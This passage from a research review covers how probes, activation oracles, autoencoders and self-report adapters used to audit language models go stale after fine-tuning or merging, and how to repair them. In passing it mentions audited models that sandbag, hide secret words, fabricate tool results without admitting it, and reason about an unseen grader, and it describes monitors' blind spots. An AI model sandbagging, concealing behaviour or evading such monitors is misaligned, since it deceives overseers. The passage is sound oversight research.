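Some of the plain sum's loss comes from the individual adapters rather than from interference between them. On their own, the maths, general and code adapters lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7, 5.3 and 2.2 points, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the merge lost. The scores come from slightly different runs, and effects on accuracy don't necessarily add up, but the merge's loss may simply be the sum of the adapters' separate effects. This also helps explain why task arithmetic did well. No adapter clearly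 helped with GSM8K, so halving all four changes moved the model back towards the base model, which scored higher.

Newer methods try to keep the changes from overlapping, or correct the merged model afterwards. Aharon and colleagues removed from each new adapter any part that wrote to directions the earlier adapters already used. This scored only two points higher on GSM8K than plainly summing the adapters. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) corrects the result of an existing merging method and gains about three points on a set of six tasks. The gain generally grows with the number of merged tasks, as expected if interference builds up. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) used a different training schedule to make the adapters easier to merge, which raised the average accuracy of a simple merge on Llama-2-7B from 47.2% to 58.5%.

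Poor merges may also be predictable in advance. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) predicts how well two models will merge from the similarity of their gradients, the overlap between the directions in which their weights changed, and the distance between those changes. A simple linear formula made better predictions than a neural network for all five merging methods tested.

### An adapter made for the wrong model

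Aharon and colleagues had originally considered two other adapters, both listed as compatible with Llama 3.1. One changed the weights so little that it had no measurable effect. The other had been trained on the previous version, Llama 3, which was the model named in its configuration file and its title, "Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA".

When these two replaced the code and medical adapters in the plain sum, the drop in the GSM8K score grew from 9.2 to 21.7 points. (The 9.2 comes from a repeat of the merge in the table, where the drop was 10.5.) Aharon and colleagues attribute the difference, 12.4 points before rounding, to the mismatch between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The Llama 3 adapter was clearly responsible, since adding it to the original four lowered the score from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the ineffective one lowered it by 0.3 points.

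It is less clear whether the mismatch was the cause, because they did not test the adapter on Llama 3 itself. The adapter's weight change was almost three times as large as the biggest in the original set, and it may have made maths performance worse on any model. A fair test would compare its effect on the two versions.

The more useful finding for auditors is that the adapter looked normal in a short test. Aharon and colleagues ran the model with and without it on ten short prompts, and the change in predictions fell within the range of the four sound adapters. Only the much longer maths test exposed the damage. An inspection adapter for the wrong version of a model would load just as smoothly, so an auditor should check which checkpoint it was trained on before reading its output.

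Such mistakes would be easy to make, because a search for one version of a model often turns up adapters for another. Aharon and colleagues found 80 public adapters by searching for Llama 3.1 or version 0.3 of Mistral-7B, but only six had the right base model and a weight change of meaningful size. This isn't a failure rate, since many of the others probably work well on the model they were made for.

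### What this implies for inspection adapters on merged models

No published study appears to have tested a self-report adapter or an adapter-based activation reader on a merge of several separately trained models. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) examines the internals and behaviour of merged models, but it does so to compare merging methods. The nearest evidence comes from Nutter and colleagues, who found that old truth probes stayed almost perfect for plain statements on grafted models. But grafting merges only one extra change, and a probe is a much simpler reader than an adapter.

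Attaching a self-report adapter is always a kind of merge, because its correction is added to the changes from fine-tuning. If the model already combines four changes, the adapter becomes the fifth, and each of the others can interfere with it through its own cross terms. The adapter was trained on hundreds of fine-tunes one at a time, which would not have covered this case.

Merging also alters the weight changes that the inspection adapter is supposed to describe. Task arithmetic shrinks them, and TIES and DARE delete individual entries, so the result is usually no longer low-rank. These alterations could matter a great deal, because in Kutsyk and Zieliński's French-phrase experiment, a different LoRA recipe was enough to make the adapter miss the behaviour on most questions.

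Even without interference, a merged model may have several behaviours, and an adapter may report the wrong one. One of the sandbagging models that Shenoy and colleagues audited also had harmless habits, planted as distractions. Their adapter often reported these alongside the sandbagging or instead of it, especially when the question was about quirks in general. Merging a dangerous model with three harmless ones could produce the same result.

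The merged model may also behave in ways its parents did not. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that merging adapters can bring back reasoning text in a model's output, and traced this to conflicts in the last few layers. An inspection adapter that correctly described each parent would then describe the merged model incompletely.

An activation reader would avoid interference between weights, but it would still receive activations from a model unlike any in its training. Measuring both risks would not take much work, because Shenoy and colleagues have released their test models and adapters. Researchers could merge models with known behaviours, check which behaviours survive, and see which of those the adapter still reports.

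### Where the comparison with task adapters fails

When a task adapter breaks, its test score falls. Gu and colleagues could see at once that a maths adapter had dropped from 81% to 40% on GSM8K, because the correct answers do not depend on the model. A self-report adapter has no fixed answer key, since the correct answer is whatever the successor has learned, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. A false report from Shenoy and colleagues' adapter also reads like a true one, typically a clear first-person sentence about a plausible bad habit.

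This difference also limits which repairs carry over. Chen and colleagues replace an outdated personal adapter by training a new one to imitate the old model's predictions. On film tags, this came within 1.7 points of retraining on the person's real choices. It works because the person's taste stays the same when the phone's model changes. A new self-report adapter trained to imitate the old one's answers would learn to describe the old model instead of the new one.

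The scores of task adapters could make inspection adapters look either more or less durable than they are. A strong new model can do many tasks unaided, so a task adapter can keep scoring well after it has stopped contributing. The model rarely reveals its hidden behaviours without help, so a failing self-report adapter's score would not be raised in this way. But a self-report adapter may tolerate a small update better than a task adapter, because it learns to work with hundreds of slightly different sets of weights rather than one.

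An auditor can partly test the old adapter by fine-tuning the successor to have a few known behaviours and checking whether the adapter reports them. This would take only a handful of fine-tuned models, far fewer than the hundreds needed to train a new adapter. Passing the test would still leave some doubt, because a behaviour recently planted with LoRA may be much easier to report than one the successor picked up during months of ordinary training.

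## Experiments on repairing or replacing a stale reader

An auditor can sometimes repair a stale activation reader without collecting new labels. The auditor keeps the reader unchanged and first passes the successor's activations through a simple function, the realignment map, which converts each one into an estimate of what the original model would have produced.

### Mapping the successor's activations back

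To fit a realignment map, the auditor runs the same text through both checkpoints and records pairs of activations, h from the original model and h′ from the successor. The auditor then looks for the matrix A and vector c that bring

Ah′ + c

as close as possible to h on average. This requires a saved copy of the original model, but nobody has to label the text.

Dingeto tested repair on models whose training continued after the readers were finished. Within 1,500 steps, the readers' performance fell to near chance in all three runs. A map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored it to its original level. The same kind of map also worked in six cases where the reader came from a model trained from a different random seed. Dingeto counts these as nine successes out of nine, but only three involve further training.

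Dingeto then restricted the map to test how flexible it had to be. A pure rotation recovered about half of what the readers had lost. Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing, while a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64, which can stretch activations as well as rotate them, recovered nearly all of it. This analysis used three pairs of models, and only one pair consisted of a model and its later checkpoint, so it is weak evidence about what further training does to activations in general.

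The models were also small. Some had eight layers and activations of 256 numbers, and were trained only on short stories that Dingeto generated from templates. The largest model that Dingeto trained further had 160 million parameters. Small models early in training may change much faster than a finished model does during fine-tuning, so 1,500 steps may not be typical of how long a reader keeps working.

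Dingeto cites concurrent work by Duan as evidence at a larger scale, on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Staleness was much milder in those models, where fine-tuning lowered the median probe's AUC by 0.04 to 0.06 and about one in seven probes fell below 0.70. Repair worked just as well. Of the 216 combinations Duan tested, 111 needed repair, and a realignment map repaired all of them.

Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, a lenient standard that the results usually exceeded. Probes for personal information, which had degraded most, returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the recovery must have come from a real correspondence between the two models' activations.

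A map can't recover information that the successor no longer has, because inputs with the same activation h′ also have the same mapped activation. For a linear probe, the limit is tighter still. The realigned probe's score is

w · (Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + (w · c + b)

which is just another linear probe on the successor's activations. With enough labelled examples, a refitted linear probe should do at least as well. The advantage of a map is that it needs no labels and can serve every reader at that layer.

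When Dingeto pulled a model's activations towards their own reconstructions, the information was lost because a reconstruction leaves out some details. The model still predicted text just as well, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the loss.

These experiments repaired probes. Nobody appears to have tested whether a realignment map would also repair an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, although the auditor could apply the map to the activations in the same way. The map would not help a self-report adapter, which takes no activations from outside.

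### Why a closer fit can give a worse probe

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun moved probes between six models from four families. This is harder than moving a probe to a successor, because separately trained models don't start with the same coordinates. They found that less flexible maps worked better, whereas Dingeto's results might suggest using the most flexible map available.

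The researchers fitted maps on 600 unlabelled sentences and compared rotations with several more flexible alternatives, including neural networks. On held-out sentences, the flexible maps' estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.66–0.71 with the true activations, against 0.60 for rotation. But probes moved by rotation performed better, with a median AUC of 0.88 over four tasks, against 0.81–0.85 for the others. Rotation still gave the best probes when the researchers used 20,000 sentences.

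The reason is that a few directions account for most of the variation in activations, and a flexible map can fit well by getting those right and neglecting the rest. Ridge regression, one of the methods tested, adds a penalty λ for large entries in the map. Suppose the two models are in fact identical. Along a direction with variance v, ridge regression then multiplies activations by

v / (v + λ)

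With λ = 1, a direction of variance 100 keeps 99% of its length, while one of variance 0.1 keeps only 9%. If these were the only two directions, the map would still explain 99.9% of the total variation. But a probe that relied on the weaker direction would lose most of its signal, while any interference from the stronger one would barely shrink.

Alpman and Altun measured the same effect in real models. The strongest quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variation in their sentences, but about 40% of the weight of a probe for maths problems lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter 7.1 times as much as the strongest, whereas a rotation doesn't shrink any direction.

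Dingeto's need for a non-orthogonal map doesn't necessarily contradict this. Dingeto had at least nine pairs of activations per dimension, whereas Alpman and Altun had less than one with 600 sentences and only five to eight with 20,000. The models, tasks and measures also differed. An auditor should choose between maps by testing the moved probe on a few labelled cases, because the map with the lower error can produce the worse probe.

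The choice of text also mattered. Using 600 sentences drawn from prose, code, dialogue and several languages, instead of only encyclopedia-style prose, raised the AUC of one probe for malicious instructions from 0.78 to 0.89 on an unfamiliar dataset.

Moving a probe saves less work than these scores suggest. On the four main tasks, a moved probe did about as well as a new one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available, and moving probes only when those texts have been deleted or can't be shared.

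Their probes for sycophancy, which predicted whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user, transferred much less well. A standard probe trained on the new model had an AUC of 0.82, while a moved probe had an AUC of only 0.62. This was partly because the old and new models often changed their answers on different prompts. Even a perfect map would not have solved this, because the moved probe had learned to predict when the old model would change its answer. The same problem can arise with a successor whenever further training changes the behaviour that the probe predicts.

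### Resetting the threshold

A repair can restore a monitor's AUC but still leave its threshold wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to 16 publicly released model updates.

When Mistral-7B's base model became a chat model, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUC fell by only 0.006. Between two versions of the Mistral chat model, false alarms instead fell to about a twentieth of their former rate, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. AUC again changed little, from 0.978 to 0.973. That update also changed how the model handles long texts, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

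False alarms at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons that started from a base model. In another nine comparisons, mostly of later updates to chat models, they doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Later updates may be safer, but Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format between the two groups, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

Realignment maps kept AUC high in all these comparisons, though none of the probes had lost much AUC before realignment. The maps did not reliably correct the false-alarm rate. With ridge regression, it was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every comparison. With rotation, it was off target in six of the nine base-model comparisons and four of the nine later ones.

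A much simpler repair worked better. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine base-model comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts to 0.98–1.02 times the target. Shifting the old threshold by the change in average score would often have failed, because updates also changed the spread of the scores.

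The new threshold controls only false alarms. With it, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts on the updated Mistral base model, down from 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble what users send. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of one collection of harmless prompts, but the moved probe flagged 31% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous. A probe trained directly on the new model flagged 27%, so retraining would not have solved the problem.

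### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto's own solution is to change the model's training so that chosen information stays easy to read. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one of the model's layers and trains them together with the model. The combined loss is

L = L_text + w · L_content

where L_text measures how badly the model predicts text, L_content measures how badly the classifiers identify the chosen content, and w sets the balance between them. The classifiers learn to identify facts about the text, such as whether a certain word appeared recently. The model can lower L_content by representing those facts in a form that a linear classifier can use.

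Dingeto tried this with 64 chosen words while continuing to train Pythia-160M. Newly trained probes then detected the words with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 in a model trained without the classifiers. The text-prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats (a 1% rise in perplexity), which was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats (a 15–22% rise in perplexity), which few developers would accept.

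The method can also fail without any sign in the training loss. In the first attempt with 512 words, the classifiers scored well by nearly always predicting that a word was absent, and the words became no easier to read. Dingeto noticed the failure only by training separate probes, and fixed it by giving rare positive examples more weight.

Further training quickly undoes RECAP's effect. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the classifiers, the AUC of newly trained probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps. After 2,000 steps it was 0.79–0.81, almost the same as without RECAP. Including the classifiers in every tenth step kept it at 0.85–0.90. A developer would therefore have to keep using RECAP in all later training, and anyone who fine-tuned an open model without it would soon lose the benefit.

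RECAP also protects only content the developer chose in advance. Words outside the chosen set were no easier to detect than in the ordinary model. RECAP could therefore help keep a known warning sign readable, but not reveal a secret that nobody thought to include.

### The cost of a new reader

Retraining an activation oracle takes a manageable amount of compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-8B in 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor and one for Llama-3.3-70B in 90 hours on the newer H200. An auditor could reuse their texts and questions for a successor model but would have to record new activations from it.

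Autoencoders take more compute to train than oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B on 16 processors for a day and a half. That is 576 processor-hours, over six times the figure for an oracle on a much larger model.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on a fine-tuned model's activations can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so retraining doesn't guarantee a better reader.

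### Adapting an autoencoder to activation differences

An auditor can also train an existing autoencoder further so that it describes what changed between two models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token and gave the difference to the autoencoder. They then continued its reinforcement learning with the reward

r = r_rec + α · m

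where r_rec rewards accurate reconstruction and m is 1 if the description contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. The results below use α = 1.

The training data came from six models with secret words, mixed with word analogies such as "king − man + woman". Seven other secret-word models were used to choose the best checkpoint, and seven more were kept for the final test. On the test models based on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The share that named another model's secret was mostly below 2%, so the autoencoder had not simply learned to list likely words.

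On Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, mainly for words that the original autoencoder had already named occasionally. After training on Qwen, the descriptions were better at naming the word, but they used fewer words associated with concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", so they were less likely to show that the model was hiding something.

All the test models had the same kind of secret as the training models, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training would help with a different kind of change, such as a new willingness to give dangerous advice. It does suggest that an auditor could train one reader on differences from several known fine-tunes and use it on later ones, instead of training a new reader for each.

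### Checking the claims of a new autoencoder

An auditor can check a replacement autoencoder with Dingeto's claim-level audit, which changes one claim at a time to see whether the reconstruction depends on it. Each edit must leave everything else unchanged. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time, and its excessive changes made the reconstruction seem to depend on about seven times as many claims as it really did. Another model made valid edits 99% of the time.

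In the released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the reconstruction score, while masking its content words left 4%. The score therefore depended on the description's general meaning, even though few individual claims had a measurable effect.

On the template stories, where Dingeto knew every fact, autoencoders also developed private codes. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, but changing either false word made the reconstruction worse. The two halves of the autoencoder had learned to use the wrong words to pass information between them. This happened in all five ordinary training runs.

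Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. An auditor who retrains an autoencoder on a successor model could run the same test, but would have to train a second reconstructor.

Probes can also check the autoencoder's claims. On Pythia-160M trained with RECAP, a probe ranked the autoencoder's true claims about the chosen words above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. An auditor could use the autoencoder to choose what to look for and probes to check what it reports, at least for properties with enough labelled examples.

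### Revalidating a reader after an update

Duan recommends retesting readers after any fine-tuning. Between 43% and 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUC after fine-tuning, compared with 1–3% after the model's weights were compressed, so spot checks may be enough after compression. Duan also trained a predictor that ranks probes by their risk of failure before they are tested on the new model. It can help an auditor decide which probes to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

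Before the update, the auditor needs to save the original checkpoint, a set of harmless prompts with their scores, and a set of cases with known answers, along with the reader's error rate on those cases.

After the update, the auditor runs the known-answer cases. These can be labelled prompts for a probe, or fine-tunes of the successor with planted behaviours for an adapter that should reveal hidden behaviour. The fine-tunes should preferably be made with more than one training recipe, since the recipe alone can make an adapter fail. The test should also include the unmodified successor, to show how often the adapter reports the planted behaviours when they are absent.

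Two controls help to interpret the results. One is the refitted reader, and the other receives no activations from the audited model. For an activation reader, this second control can be the text-only copy of the model that Li and colleagues used. For a self-report adapter, the closest equivalent is to ask the successor the same question with the adapter removed.

| Old reader | Refitted reader | Control without activations or adapter | Likely explanation |
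|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The old reader still works on these cases |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | The old reader is stale |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The new reader has a blind spot or trained badly |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or neither reader can use it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The cases are too easy to test the reader |

An auditor can refit a stale probe where labels exist and try a realignment map where they don't. Either way, the threshold then needs to be reset. For oracles, the auditor should compare the old and new oracles' answers and investigate any disagreements. Each of these steps has been useful in at least one study, but nobody seems to have tried them all on the same update.

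### Test cases that no longer work

Known-answer cases can also go out of date, particularly when the successor is more capable. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's questions about a text's writer or period were a useful test only because Qwen3-8B answered them poorly from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 answers them much better, so its autoencoder could score well without revealing anything hidden.

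Other cases stop working because the model no longer makes the mistake they depend on. In one test, Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where Qwen got the last question wrong, then removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. The autoencoder was supposed to show whether the mark had influenced the answer. A successor that never followed the mark would provide no positive examples.

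Another test gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and used the cases where Qwen invented a result without admitting it. An auditor can reuse these scenarios only if the successor also invents results reasonably often. Even then, the old labels can't be reused, because the successor may invent results in different cases. Alpman and Altun's sycophancy probes had the same problem.

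Bazzani and Mossing suggest checking whether the new model can already report the hidden property and, if it can, choosing another property. A good replacement would help the model predict text but is something it can't reliably state when asked. They checked this for Qwen with 32 wordings of the question, which reduces the risk that a property seems hidden only because the question was badly worded. However, using new cases makes it harder to compare the reader's performance before and after the update. Running them on the old checkpoint too would help, provided they also work there.

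### What developers say about updates

Developers already use readers on models that are still changing, but they have published little about how they keep the readers up to date. According to Bazzani and Mossing, auditors commonly use autoencoders before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers at Anthropic used autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

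Google DeepMind uses probes to detect attempts at cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) focus on changes in what users send, especially the move from short prompts to very long ones. Training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Probes that cost less to train are also easier to refit for each new model.

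*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor built for one model and lists transfer to other deployed systems as an open problem. Shire and Kim acknowledge that they only assumed a developer would replace a model while keeping the old probe and threshold. Companies may already refit their probes with every release. If so, the failures Shire and Kim measured would matter mainly to outside auditors and anyone who reuses a published reader.
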